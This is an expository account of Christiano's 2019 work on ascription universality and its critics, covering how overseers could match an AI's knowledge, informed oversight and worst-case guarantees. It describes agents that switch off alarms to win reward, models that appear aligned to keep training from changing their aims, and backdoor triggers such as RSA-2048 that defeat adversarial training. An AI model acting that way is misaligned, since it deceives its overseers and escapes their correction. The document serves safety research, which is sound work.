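Dominance depends on how A and C are built, as well as on the estimates they give. Two computations can give the same estimate, one because it did the calculation and the other because somebody typed the result into it. An observer might trust the first and not the second, even if the typed-in result is right. Shah illustrated this with the unsolved question of whether P equals NP, roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. One short program can print "yes" and another "no". One of them is right, but neither gives anyone a reason to believe its answer, so A need not match the correct one. The definition relies on the observer's trust, so it doesn't have to define justified belief.

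The definition is restricted to "nice" properties to prevent paradoxes. Christiano described a nice property as simple to define and *open*, which roughly means that one can confirm it by reading finitely many entries in the tables, each to limited precision. For example, "A's estimate is between 0.89 and 0.91" qualifies, unlike "A's estimate is exactly 0.9".

This may not be enough. Let X be 1 if A's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. An observer who learns that A's estimate is below one half knows that X is 1, and so cannot adopt A's estimate. But "below one half" is an open property. Christiano also wrote that continuity was the minimum plausible condition for avoiding such paradoxes, and Shimi thought this was what he really wanted. A continuous Φ would be a matter of degree, so it could not sharply separate an estimate just below one half from one just above. Christiano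 said he was not sure he had exactly the right property, especially where X depends on the behavior of A or C.

### An overseer that grows with C

No fixed A can dominate every computation, because there are always larger programs with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defined universality for a family of systems, A[C], whose power grows with C. (Shimi's first draft treated this as a different algorithm for each C, but Christiano corrected him, saying that the dependence on C is about the resources A can use.) The family A is *ascription universal*, for an observer 𝔼 and a language L, if for every computation C, the beliefs that A[C] states in L dominate every set of beliefs that a reasonable procedure ascribes to C.

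The definition is useful only if A[C] needs to be just slightly more powerful than C. Christiano compared this to a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any other computer's program with only a modest slowdown. When a commenter asked how much simpler C had to be, Christiano gave targets, one of which was that max-HCH with budget kn should dominate max-HCH with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1. The budget limits how much computation the tree of humans and optimizers can use.

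If k is 3, dominating a computation of a million steps takes three million steps, and dominating one of a billion takes three billion. A second overseer that dominated the first would need nine times as many steps as the original computation, which is a lot but possible. If the required number of steps grew as n² instead, an overseer for the million-step computation would need a trillion steps, a million times as many as the agent, and that ratio would keep growing as the agent improved by running longer computations.

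The target for debate was for n rounds to dominate any fast computation with n − 1 alternations. An alternation is a switch between "there is a move" and "for every reply", as in the claim that White has a move that wins whatever Black does next.

### The idealized and practical regimes

Christiano wanted to know whether A could be universal under two different sets of assumptions. In the *idealized regime*, optimization is perfect and A depends only on how complex C is. A doesn't get to look at C. Besides debate and max-HCH, he suggested a scheme in which HCH provides two functions. Info(a, Q) rates how helpful a piece of advice a would be for answering the question Q, and Answer(Q, a) gives the answer that HCH reaches with that advice. The optimizer finds the best advice a\* among all texts about as long as the description of C, and

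A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a\*).

Shah explained how perfect optimization makes it plausible that A could match a computation it has never seen. For example, to decide whether AI threatens human survival, one computation might study fixed-point theorems, another might study neural networks, and a third might predict how democratic institutions would respond. A has to match what each of them justifiably concludes. A perfect optimizer can pick out the most important of these arguments without using any computation, so A needs only about as much computation as the agent that produced it. A must also state the result in plain English, even if C holds it in some encoding of its own, and Shah was not sure whether this would work.

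In the *practical regime*, optimization is limited, as it is for every real overseer, but A can use C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, A might be a debate whose debaters train jointly with C and share its weights and activations throughout. A might also be max-HCH trained jointly with C, with an overseer who can look up individual training examples, or HCH with interpretability tools that show what C is computing and how its behavior relates to the data.

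Christiano did not expect a practical version to be universal unless its idealized version was. This leaves two questions, whether the procedure would be universal with perfect optimization and whether shared weights or interpretability can make up for imperfect optimization. He thought none of his practical candidates would be universal without some further mechanism. He preferred to study the idealized versions, to learn what universality requires before dealing with the algorithmic difficulties. He expected that even the idealized versions would need humans with restricted inputs, much like the low-bandwidth overseers of 2018.

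### Trust in place of truth

The definition requires only that the observer *believe* A is better informed than C, and that belief could be wrong. Christiano thought this was good enough, because people work on AI safety when they have reasons to expect something to go wrong. Suppose C forms a plan to trick A. If A is universal from the observer's point of view, the observer does not expect the plan to succeed. The plan is then no longer a reason to expect something bad to happen, though something bad still may, and people should keep looking for other reasons to expect it.

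A commenter asked whether "expect" meant a probability above one half, and what a trick would look like. Christiano replied that he meant something much stronger than a fixed probability of failure. If C is up to something that A can't detect, that fact gives the observer no evidence that anything bad is about to happen. In the first of his two simplified examples, C proposes a computer design with a backdoor, and if the backdoor would work, A[C] knows about it. In the second, C's design exploits a predictable flaw in A's reasoning, such as too much optimism about some kind of activity. A[C] knows about that too, and if it still reasons the same way, it in some sense endorses doing so.

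Christiano granted that C will sometimes beat A by luck, when C makes an assumption that A considers silly but that turns out to be right. He also acknowledged that someone who searches through many computations may find one that tricks A. In that case, he said, one should apply the definition to the entire process, including the search.

### Facts that only the observer knows

The definition has an odd consequence. Suppose that the observer has just thought of a random digit, 7, and let X be that digit. The left side of the equation is 7 whatever the observer learns about A and C, so A has to say 7 as well. No overseer could know this, and it has nothing to do with C. A commenter who raised the problem proposed a weaker condition:

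𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

In this version, A does not need to be right about X. Once the observer has heard A's estimate, learning more about A and C should make no difference. The random digit is no longer a problem, because both sides are 7 however badly A guesses.

The reply was a counterexample, which the backdoor case can illustrate. Two servers are for sale, and exactly one has a backdoor. A and C both know that it is server 1, but the observer does not. The observer is going to buy server 1, and only the observer knows this. Let X be 1 if the server they buy has a backdoor and 0 otherwise. A doesn't know which server they will buy, so A's estimate of X is 0.5. The observer hears this estimate and keeps their own at 0.5. The observer then learns, as part of Φ, that A believes the backdoor is in server 1, and raises their estimate to 1. The two sides of the weaker condition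 are 0.5 and 1, so it fails too, although A knows everything C knows.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano accepted that universality depends heavily on the observer. A debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. He didn't think this was necessarily a big problem. One might be able to conclude that Google's engineers believe their AI serves its users' interests reasonably well. A user with different beliefs might disagree, but that is true of any product the engineers build, however good their intentions. The engineers could design the AI to defer to users where they disagree, though at some point the evaluation has to rest on somebody's beliefs.

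Shah pointed out that the definition also requires the observer to trust A over their own opinion. If the observer learns that A puts X at 0.6, the right side is 0.6, so the left side must be 0.6 whatever the observer thought before. This applies only while Φ is limited to A and C. If the observer also heard from a third party who knew something else, the definition would not require them to keep following A.

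### An observer too weak to tell

Restricting what the humans see makes the dependence on the observer worse. An observer who has the know-how that low-bandwidth overseers lose will find that A lacks it, so A will fail the definition. Christiano suggested evaluating A from the position of an *impoverished* observer, who lacks the same know-how. But somebody then has to judge whether that position is good enough, and he saw that this risks begging the question.

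A commenter asked Christiano why it should reassure someone that an observer who knows less than they do expects that C can't trick A. Christiano agreed that either C really can't trick A, or it can and the observer is too weak to tell. He defended the approach with an example from chemistry. Suppose you are convinced that you would expect good results from an AI if you didn't know much chemistry. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that any chemist could have foreseen, but he argued that on the whole you should be pretty happy.

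The example is persuasive because chemistry is only one subject and most dangers lie outside it. But people use the know-how that a restricted overseer loses on nearly every subject, and they may need it to notice that something is wrong. Christiano called the problem an artifact of a deficient definition and said that a system universal only from an impoverished perspective might or might not be safe. He saw some appeal in such perspectives, because nobody could put everything they know into a proof that an AI is safe to run. He expected the definition to change before anyone built a system that met it only in this weak sense.

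### Beliefs that behavior does not reveal

Another commenter objected to the ascription procedures themselves, which he took to be, roughly, ways of deducing an agent's beliefs from its outputs. He had shown that one can't in general deduce an agent's *preferences* from its outputs, even by favoring simple explanations, and he thought beliefs had the same problem. If a chess program gives away its queen, it may be trying to win and believe that the sacrifice works, or it may be trying to lose and believe that it doesn't. Choosing between these interpretations requires an assumption about how rational the program is, and the commenter concluded that this amounts to prescribing beliefs to the agent instead of discovering them.

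Christiano partly addressed this when someone asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition, or whether a program that converts image files has an opinion about which format is better. He replied that he was not assuming any fact of the matter about what a system believes. One could even ascribe to the addition program beliefs about what pleases God, and A could easily dominate them, because the program has done nothing to make them accurate. C is hard to dominate only where it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

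A can therefore be tested against both versions of the chess program without anyone deciding which is the true one. The definition still depends on which procedures count as "reasonable". If the permitted procedures are too weak, they may miss something the model has worked out, and A can pass without knowing that thing. If they are too strong, they work out the answers themselves, and no A can pass. Christiano had only examples to show where the boundary lies, so two people could accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given overseer meets it.

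### Arguments that convince without being valid

A perfect optimizer that looks for the argument a human finds most useful may find one that is convincing for the wrong reasons. Shah pointed out that the definition doesn't prevent this. The definition requires the observer to trust A's beliefs over their own and over C's, and an observer can trust a belief that rests on a convincing but invalid argument. Shah thought, but wasn't sure, that Christiano hoped to deal with this by restricting the humans' inputs and having HCH check its own computations.

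An observer who suspects in advance that A chooses arguments for how persuasive they are will not trust what A says, so A does not dominate C for that observer. The objection is therefore strongest when the observer doesn't suspect anything. The definition can then certify an overseer that is wrong, because the certification is only as reliable as the observer's judgment of the whole procedure.

### When the knowledge is in the training process

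Christiano argued that A can't safely ignore a computation just because nobody understands it, since an observer may still have reason to trust it. Suppose that C searches through simple programs for one that labels a set of training images well, and then runs that program on a new image. The program might respond to a particular curve that tends to appear in pictures of dogs, so one could say that C "believes" the new image contains that curve. The observer doesn't know why the program works, but expects it to be right about the new image because it did well on the training images. A therefore has to understand what the program implies about the new image.

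Matching C's outputs would not be enough either. A process might make true statements to earn people's trust, then exploit that trust later. An overseer could confirm that every statement was true, but to dominate the process it would also have to know what the process was planning.

In the example with the dog pictures, C includes the search that found the program. Evan Hubinger (2019), in *Nuances with ascription universality*, explained why leaving the search out would be a mistake. He started from a slightly different version of the definition, in which a system is universal if its explicit beliefs contain as much information, relative to what we know now, as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. An AI that is plotting against its programmers fails this test, because they could learn something from an ascription based on its internal reasoning that they could not learn from its answers.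 But suppose someone replaces the AI with a lookup table of its outputs for every input. The table takes the same deceptive actions but does no reasoning. Anyone who looks only at what happens inside the table will find nothing hidden and may conclude that it is safe.

Hubinger worried that training could produce something similar to a giant lookup table, though he did not expect anyone to build an AI that way. A trained network might do no searching or planning of its own and still be unsafe, because the process that set its weights did the searching. This could realistically happen through distillation, in which a powerful amplified team trains a faster model. The team may work out a strategy, and the model may learn the resulting responses without the reasoning behind them.

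Christiano replied that the lookup table is easy to dominate in his sense. The table does no reasoning itself, so an overseer can ignore any malicious reasoning that went into designing it. The training process that produced the table can be hard to dominate, and he thought people should be interested in that computation. The two therefore agreed on what an overseer has to cover, although they used different definitions. Hubinger thought it would not be hard to extend the definition to the training process, by also counting the beliefs of any system that helped create the one in question.

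Meeting the requirement in practice could be much harder. According to Hubinger, even if interpretability research made every part of a finished network readable, that might not guarantee universality unless the training process were equally transparent. An overseer who gets only the finished weights might read everything in them without learning why training produced them.

### How much of the definition to keep

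Shimi recommended reading Christiano's proposal mainly as posing an open problem, to which ascription universality is only a partial solution. The problem is to find a theory of what it means for one system to understand everything useful about another. He thought the intuitions behind the problem mattered more than the mathematical details. He was also disappointed that so few people had taken it up. Apart from Shah's commentary and Hubinger's post, he found only a handful of comments on the Alignment Forum, the main discussion site for such work, and most of them asked for clarification.

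He had his own doubts about the partial solution. When he first read Christiano's defense of subjective trust, he took it to mean that risks don't matter as long as humans can't see them, and he strongly disagreed. Hubinger reminded him that the observer must fail to see the risk even after learning any finite amount of information about the beliefs of A and C. Shimi no longer thought the defense was trivially wrong, but he still wasn't sure it was enough.

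His reading fits how Christiano treated the definition. Christiano hoped for a later version that would not depend on an observer, probably one that dealt directly with justified belief, but he saw no immediate way to get there. Philosophers had long worked on very similar problems without making the kind of progress he needed. Geoffrey Irving, his colleague at OpenAI, was already using the name "belief closure" for a property similar to Hubinger's version. Christiano thought that version was probably the better approach in the long run, but his own was easier to use in the arguments he wanted to make. He expected the right definition to depend closely on its uses, and thought people should refine it while exploring what it could do.

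## 2019: what a universal overseer was meant to achieve

Christiano published four more posts alongside the definition, each applying it to a different problem: how to reward an agent, how to prevent a trained agent from turning harmful in a new situation, how to plan with a learned model of the world, and how HCH could check its own work. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he referred readers to these posts for why he believed that the alignment of iterated amplification (whether it keeps pursuing what people want) depends largely on whether HCH is ascription universal.

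### An agent that defends a computer system

In 2016 Christiano had explained informed oversight with the example of a copied painting. In 2019 he used an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The owner gives the agent a high reward whenever the system appears to have escaped attack, so training favors any action that leaves the owner believing nothing happened. The agent can achieve this by stopping attacks, or by disabling the logs and alarms that would have revealed them. Similarly, an agent whose job is to acquire resources can convince its owner that an account holds money that doesn't exist.

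The owner could watch everything the agent does, recording every bit that crosses an interface, and still learn almost nothing, because a sequence of bits can look innocent and cause enormous damage. In Christiano's view, failing to understand the agent's actions can leave the owner as open to a hidden attack as failing to see them.

Wei Dai asked how the agent could come to understand more than its overseer. Christiano answered that training repeatedly adjusts the agent's parameters and keeps whatever leads to successful actions, including ways of reasoning about the world. The overseer can look at the same data, but its explicit procedure may not find every pattern the agent has learned.

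Universality would provide that guarantee. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a, which lies within fixed limits. As in the definition, 𝔼¹ stands for the overseer's beliefs, 𝔼² for the agent's, and 𝔼 for those of the observer who must decide whether to rely on the arrangement. The argument, which Shah's commentary outlines, has five steps.

1. The overseer rewards each action with the value it expects the action to have: R(a) = 𝔼¹[U(a)].
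2. The agent chooses a₁ over a₂. By assumption it always chooses the action with the higher reward, so R(a₁) > R(a₂).
3. Putting steps 1 and 2 together, 𝔼¹[U(a₁)] > 𝔼¹[U(a₂)]. The overseer expects a₁ to be better.
4. Let Φ be this fact, along with anything the observer has learned about the agent's beliefs. Because the overseer dominates the agent, 𝔼[U(a₁) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a₁)] | Φ], and the same equation holds for a₂.
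5. Given Φ, the overseer's estimate for a₁ is certain to be higher than its estimate for a₂. Therefore 𝔼[U(a₁) | Φ] > 𝔼[U(a₂) | Φ], and the observer must also expect a₁ to be better.

For example, let a₁ be installing a security patch that takes the system offline for an hour, and let a₂ be switching off the alarm. Suppose the owner would value these at 0.8 and 0.1 if they knew everything the agent knows. An overseer that goes by the alarm scores a₁ at 0.8 and a₂ at 1, so it trains the agent to switch off the alarm. A universal overseer knows whatever the agent knows about why the alarm is silent, so it scores a₂ at 0.1, and the agent installs the patch.

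Step 2 assumes that there is no *distribution shift*, meaning that the agent doesn't meet situations different enough from its training to change how it chooses. The conclusion also only compares actions, so if every action the agent can think of is bad, it will pick the one that the overseer considers least bad. And the observer only *expects* a₁ to be better, because a definition based on trust can't establish more than that.

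One commenter on Christiano's work described an attack that the agent never plans. While thinking about an unrelated topic, the agent happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. An overseer that reads the agent's thoughts will find no hostile intent. The attack emerges because training reinforces whatever scores well. A reply suggested that the overseer inspect the whole sequence of agents produced during training, look for a developing attack, and retrain from just before it began. This would work only if the overseer is already hard to exploit. The reply gave some grounds for hope, since many attacks of this kind rely on the agent knowing something the overseer doesn't. In terms of the derivation, the overseer has to dominate the entire training run as well as the resulting agent.

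### Dai's objection: reject what you don't understand

Dai thought an overseer could avoid the problem much more easily by giving a low score to any action whose rationale it can't follow. This limits the agent to what its overseer understands, but later rounds of amplification produce overseers that understand more. If that isn't enough, the agent can submit an explanation with its action for the overseer to use as a hint.

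Christiano replied that an overseer that rejects whatever it doesn't understand would give up competitiveness. Some action X may work well although it is very hard to find out why, and he thought it plausible that people rely heavily on such regularities when they act intelligently. This overseer would never allow X. Amplification may eventually explain X, but the agent that makes this possible will be much more capable and will have found a more sophisticated action Y that works for reasons its overseer can't yet follow, so the overseer never catches up.

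He didn't think explanations would be enough. The overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, which the agent has no reason to volunteer. A second agent could look for such hints, but that turns the scheme into debate, and whether debate works is a separate question. An agent can also know something from a complicated regularity spread over its training data, and a hint may not convey that regularity to the overseer.

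Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't simply observe that X works. Suppose an agent trained on years of network traffic learns to delay certain packets by a few milliseconds, and reported break-ins fall. An overseer who approves the delay for this reason can't tell whether it disrupts the attackers or the alarm, since reports would fall either way, but the agent may know which. Christiano said that an overseer who accepts an action because it worked faces the original problem again, since the agent may know why the action only looked good.

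He also doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" was a clear rule. Every real action has many consequences, and the overseer understands only some of them. It can't rule out consequences it has never thought of. For example, the main effect of a firewall change may be clear, but the change may also open a path that only the agent has noticed.

Dai next suggested that the overseer ask itself how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions themselves understand why those decisions work, unless they were lucky or ran a very powerful search, and that powerful searches are frightening for the same reason as the agent. Dai objected that a person can make the same mistake without any agent. Someone with an imperfect detector might try many ways of protecting a network, happen on one that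 fools the detector into reporting no attack, conclude that it works, and do more of it. Christiano had already granted that an overseer sometimes has to approve an action because similar actions turned out well before, and that it runs the same risks once it reasons this way.

Dai and Christiano disagreed partly because they had different overseers in mind. Dai assumed that the overseer rewards an action only if it can itself foresee good consequences, as in Christiano's earlier proposals. Christiano explained that he had claimed at different times that this cautious overseer isn't competitive and that the obvious remedy, rewarding actions that turn out well, isn't safe. Dai remarked that the new post went straight to the danger and didn't seem to mention competitiveness. He asked for an example of what the cautious overseer would lose, and remained unsure that the problem was real.

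The case for informed oversight depends on both claims, because a developer who can accept some loss of performance could just follow Dai's advice. How much performance the developer would lose is an empirical question, and neither of them had data on it. The argument about X and Y shows only how a cautious overseer could fall behind.

Dai also asked whether distillation by imitation would avoid the difficulty. Christiano thought it partly would. A model that copies its overseer's answers gets a sound training signal without informed oversight, but its developers still need informed oversight to check that sophisticated reasoning inside the model won't lead it to behave badly on new inputs. He expected competitive systems to need reward anyway. Dai questioned this. People usually prefer reward to imitation because they have no demonstrator, because scoring takes less effort than demonstrating,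 or because they want to outperform the demonstrator. He thought none of these reasons applied when the amplified overseer can perform the task at the level its developers want.

A universal overseer also must not take too much compute to run. Christiano considered an overseer that uses ten times as much compute as the agent acceptable if it scores fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions. Overseeing would then take no more compute in total than running the agent. The agent would have to learn from partial feedback, and Dai asked whether such training could keep up with ordinary training. He suspected that an agent with such a complicated overseer might use much of its capacity to predict the overseer, leaving less for finding good actions. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

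### A policy that waits for a number

Christiano's post on worst-case guarantees drops the assumption that there is no distribution shift. It considers an agent that is no longer scored after training and meets a situation unlike any it has seen. A *worst-case guarantee* would rule out unacceptable behavior on every possible input. Developers have to obtain this guarantee during training, before they know which inputs the agent will encounter.

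Christiano's example of what could go wrong, which he called simple but silly, is a model that picks a cryptographic puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, behaves badly when it sees a solution, and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone who has the primes can check them by multiplying, but nobody had found them, so the model will pass every test until someone does. A comment under *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a post about models that hide their aims from the people training them, quotes the passage.

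A universal overseer may not catch this. It knows what the agent knows now, so if the agent is planning a betrayal, the overseer knows about the plan. But an agent with this policy may not be planning anything. On each training input it looks for the two primes, doesn't find them and does its job. Shah explained that one can't really say the agent "knows" that it will deceive anyone in the future. The bad behavior exists only as a rule about what the agent would do if it found the primes.

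*Adversarial training* is a way to look for such rules. A second model, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the first model behaves unacceptably, and training penalizes the first model for its behavior on them. But the adversary can make the RSA-2048 policy misbehave only by showing it the factors, and even an adversary that understands the policy perfectly can't do this, because it can't factor the number either.

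Testing a wider range of inputs doesn't solve the problem. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* argues that no set of test inputs will cover everything a model could meet, particularly in the future, and that any gap leaves room for bad behavior. If training penalizes bad behavior wherever the tests find it, a model can avoid the penalty by behaving badly only on inputs the tests don't cover. The post treats RSA-2048 as an extreme case of a general difficulty, and predicts that a solution for it would also work for milder changes.

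Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives another reason not to rely on good performance during training. A model might learn from its inputs what its developers reward before training has made it pursue that itself. It could then appear aligned to keep training from changing its own aim. Developers would see high scores whether or not the model was aligned, so Hubinger concluded that they might need a separate method to guarantee acceptable behavior.

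### Describing a situation instead of producing it

Christiano's solution was to let the adversary propose a *pseudo-input*, a description of a situation instead of an actual input. The adversary can propose "the world in which the agent sees that RSA-2048 has been factored" without having to factor it, and the overseer asks how the agent would behave there. Hubinger developed this idea under the name *relaxed adversarial training*. "Relaxed" comes from formal verification, the mathematical checking of programs, where people often replace a hard condition with a broader one that is easier to check.

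Nobody can run a model on a description, so the overseer has to work out what the model would do from its internals. Hubinger therefore concluded that the approach depends on progress in transparency. He wanted tools that could separate a model into the parts involved in its internal optimization, such as its picture of the world, its objective and its method of searching for actions. The overseer could be an amplified version of the model, which should know everything the unamplified version knows. A contributor to Shah's newsletter agreed that the adversary would need to see inside the model, but was less certain that it would need the model separated in this way.

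The difficult part is deciding which descriptions to allow. The adversary must always be able to find a bad pseudo-input if there is one, but a good agent must still be able to pass. Every agent would fail if the rules allowed descriptions like "the world in which the agent kills all humans", which describes the failure itself. But if the rules are too strict, the adversary may be unable to describe the one situation in which a particular agent is dangerous.

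The adversary may also describe a situation that can never happen. A commenter on the same post about deceptive models pointed out that "the model behaves badly if X" proves little unless X is possible. Requiring the adversary to prove that X is possible would fix this but create a new loophole. A model could behave badly only when given a text whose SHA-512 value, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. People strongly suspect that such a text exists, but no one has proved it, so the adversary could not report this model.

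One could ask for a probability instead of a proof. The risk from a pseudo-input is the chance that the situation it describes occurs, multiplied by the chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model will ever see the factors of RSA-2048, and it would certainly misbehave if it did, the risk is 1 percent. A text with the all-zero fingerprint would be practically impossible to find, so the risk from that trigger is close to zero. Somebody still has to estimate these probabilities, which concern a future the overseer may understand poorly.

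Another commenter suggested changing the model instead of its input. If some part of the model implements "if RSA-2048 is factored, do harm", the adversary could edit it to read "do harm" and observe the result. The commenter recognized that this test could also reject a useful model, such as one with a part that predicts what a hostile opponent will do. Someone replied that the rule could be implemented in a disguised form. Telling whether two circuits compute the same function generally takes a great deal of computation, so a small edit might not be enough to make a well-disguised model act as though it had seen the factors.

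Informed oversight and worst-case guarantees therefore require transparency about different things. To reward an action, the overseer has to know what the agent knows about that action. To guarantee good behavior later, it also has to know when the agent would behave differently. Christiano considered informed oversight a prerequisite for both, since even if an adversary finds a situation where the agent behaves unacceptably, someone has to be able to recognize that behavior as unacceptable. He wasn't sure that the eventual solution to either would look like what people in the field call transparency.

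### Planning with a learned model of the world

In the cases so far, the agent learns directly which actions earn a high reward. In *model-based* reinforcement learning, a model instead predicts what will happen after each action, a utility function scores each outcome, and a planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome. Christiano considered using iterated amplification or HCH to learn a range of possible models and utility functions, and leaving the planning to any standard algorithm, such as the tree search that Go programs use.

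A learned collection of models of the world can contain a malicious one. The system gives more weight to models that predict well. One model might amount to a description of an agent with its own aims, which predicts accurately to gain weight and then, at an important moment, makes a false prediction to steer the planner.

Christiano saw two ways a universal HCH could prevent this. It could examine the hypotheses one at a time and remove the malicious ones. A malicious hypothesis contains a computation that knows its own goals, so a universal HCH would know them too. Alternatively, HCH could supply a better *prior*, the weights given to the hypotheses before any data come in. A universal HCH's prior must be better than the one the malicious hypothesis uses in its own reasoning, so the malicious hypothesis should predict worse than HCH as a whole and lose its influence.

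Small differences in accuracy compound quickly. Suppose HCH typically assigns a probability of 0.80 to what actually happens, and the malicious hypothesis assigns 0.78. Each observation multiplies the weight of the malicious hypothesis relative to HCH by 0.78/0.80 = 0.975. After a thousand observations, the relative weight has fallen by a factor of about 10¹¹. A hypothesis with a share w of the total weight can change the combined probability of any event by at most w, so by then the malicious hypothesis can barely affect the combined predictions.

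The better prior doesn't require anyone to recognize malice, but it works only if the malicious hypothesis predicts worse than HCH. If the hypothesis started with 1 percent of the weight and predicted as well as HCH, it would still have 1 percent when its predictions began to mislead the planner. That may be enough to change a decision when the options are close or the stakes are extreme. The filter requires HCH to identify every malicious hypothesis that matters, but it can remove even one that has predicted perfectly.

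Planning takes more than good predictions, because the utility function has to extract what people care about from those predictions. Suppose the model is a detailed physics simulation that gives the position and motion of every particle in a hospital, and the planner wants to know whether the patients are happy. The simulation doesn't label patients or happiness, so somebody has to find the people among the particles and then judge how they are doing.

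Universality is necessary here because any fact the model knows might matter to how good an outcome is, and a utility function can't take into account a fact it lacks. One can hope that universality is also sufficient. If the simulation in some sense "knows" whether the patients are happy, a universal HCH knows it as well and can report it. Shah noted that this depends on details of what "know" means, which nobody had worked out, and on what kind of universality is achievable in practice. Even if the particle positions determine how the patients feel, a computation that lists the positions doesn't necessarily know how they feel, and a reasonable ascription procedure wouldn't necessarily attribute that knowledge to it.

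### HCH as its own checker

All of these arguments depend on HCH, or an approximation of it, being trustworthy. Christiano was concerned that an arbitrarily large tree of people (10¹⁰⁰ humans in Shah's commentary) could develop harmful aims that none of its members hold. In such a population, the ideas that people were most likely to pass on would spread. This selection should be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans, so it could be quite dangerous.

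The proposed remedy is *filtered-HCH*, in which HCH checks its own work before releasing it. To answer a question Q, it proceeds as follows.

1. A person works on Q and sends any subquestions to filtered-HCH.
2. The questions, subquestions and answers together form a transcript.
3. A second procedure, Filter, uses filtered-HCH to find the best argument that something in the transcript is problematic.
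4. Filter asks filtered-HCH whether, in light of that argument, the transcript really is problematic.
5. Filter carries out this check three times and goes with the majority. If the majority finds a problem, filtered-HCH returns the symbol ⊥ in place of an answer.

The people who produce the answer rely on the transcript as their own work, while the checkers treat it as material from a stranger who may be trying to deceive them. Christiano hoped that any malicious process in the tree would have to "know" why its attack could succeed. If filtered-HCH is universal with respect to everything smaller versions of HCH can compute, it knows this too and can withhold the answer. The people in the tree still have to decide what counts as problematic, because the procedure doesn't define it.

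Shah estimated how much the check would help in a simple case. Suppose an HCH computation with budget n turns malicious with probability ε, regardless of its input or what happened in earlier calls. The checker needs a larger budget, kn, so each check turns malicious with probability about kε. A majority vote of three checks goes wrong only if at least two of them turn malicious, and Shah estimated the probability of this at about k²ε².

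With ε = 10⁻⁶ and k = 10, each check fails with probability 10⁻⁵, and k²ε² is 10⁻¹⁰. The exact figure is about three times as large, because there are three pairs of checks that could fail together. For a check that fails with probability p, the majority fails with probability

3p² − 2p³,

which comes to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for p = 10⁻⁵. This is still more than three thousand times smaller than the original one in a million. The gain depends on k²ε being much less than 1, and here it is 10⁻⁴. If HCH failed once in 300 attempts, with the same k, three checks would give almost no improvement.

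Voting works well here because "Is there a problem?" is a yes-or-no question. Three good answers to an open question, such as how to design a transit system, may all differ, leaving no majority to follow. For this reason, Shah considered filtered-HCH significantly better than Christiano's earlier scheme, which repeated work to make amplification more reliable.

The estimate assumes that the checks fail independently and that no particular input makes failure more likely. If the three checks always failed together, voting would not help, and a bad transcript would pass with probability kε = 10⁻⁵, ten times the failure rate HCH had at the start. Independence is reasonable if failures are random slips, but not if the transcript causes them. All three checks use the same transcript, and a malicious process could have written part of it to mislead them. Suppose one transcript misleads each check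 with probability 0.9. The majority is then wrong with probability 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 = 0.972, which is higher than the 0.9 for a single check.

Low-bandwidth oversight is supposed to make such cases rarer by limiting each person to a small set of inputs. Nobody in the tree would read a whole transcript, so a persuasive document could not convince a reader all at once.

But a tree of uncorrupted people can still carry out a harmful computation. Someone who responds to two words at a time acts much like one component of a computer, and a computer with sound components can run a harmful program. Shah understood the hope to be that a malicious process built "on top of" well-meaning people can make up only a small part of the whole. A small instance of filtered-HCH, too small for the malicious process to run on, might then be able to detect it. If so, people could secure small instances first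 and use them to check larger ones. But this argument assumes that the malicious part must be small, and universality alone doesn't imply that.

### Which uses persuaded Shah

In January 2020, a year after the posts appeared, Shah said that he hadn't really understood them on a first reading. He believed the application to informed oversight most. The whole problem there seemed to him to be that the overseer doesn't know everything the agent knows, which universality straightforwardly fixes. He saw this as the main reason to care about universality. This makes the argument easy to accept, but all the difficulty then lies in building an overseer that meets the definition.

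He had been skeptical of an earlier version of Christiano's approach to worst-case guarantees, which combined adversarial training, verification and interpretability. The new version made him significantly more optimistic because it cleared up two misunderstandings. Verification was meant to provide relaxations such as pseudo-inputs, which make the adversary's job easier. He had thought it was meant to prove that an agent is beneficial, which would require someone to define "beneficial". Interpretability was meant to help the overseer and the adversary, which, unlike humans, can grow more capable along with the agent. He had thought it was meant to help humans understand the agent.

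He still expected a guarantee to be hard to obtain, because adversarial training has to eliminate every vulnerability, and missing even one can be enough for a catastrophe. But the adversary only has to find situations in which the agent is deliberately working against people. These might form a natural category that the adversary could recognize without examining each input closely. Shah thought experiments could provide evidence about this, though success in every case researchers try would not rule out a trigger like RSA-2048 that appears only later.

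He didn't understand the post well enough to judge filtered-HCH. He wanted a concrete example of how malicious optimization could arise on top of HCH when each person sees only inputs from a small set on which they are secure. In his reply to Hubinger, Christiano had said he expected the right definition of universality to serve both informed oversight and securing HCH. Both uses require HCH to know at least as much as the computations it checks. Christiano's reasons for expecting that it would were informal, based on how a careful reasoner might handle the kinds of programs that machine learning finds.

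## 2019: kinds of reasoning an overseer might fail to match

Christiano gave those reasons in an appendix to *Towards formalizing universality*, where he considered how an overseer could learn what each of several kinds of computation knows. He warned that the appendix was extremely informal. In most of his examples, a computation C starts with historical questions whose answers people already have. It searches through programs for one, f, that predicts those answers well, and then runs f on new questions. Fitting a neural network to data and then using it is roughly a case of this. The overseer is HCH, which can look at the historical data and follow what f does.

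### What a good record implies

An opaque program f can cause an overseer trouble even if the overseer can run it too, because f's answers are only a small part of what its success supports. Christiano himself raised the objection that an overseer with reason to trust f can simply run it, and that without such a reason, C's beliefs don't deserve trust either.

As with the curve in the pictures of dogs, f's record gives people a reason to believe intermediate results that never appear in its output. An overseer that dominates C must already have taken all of these results into account.

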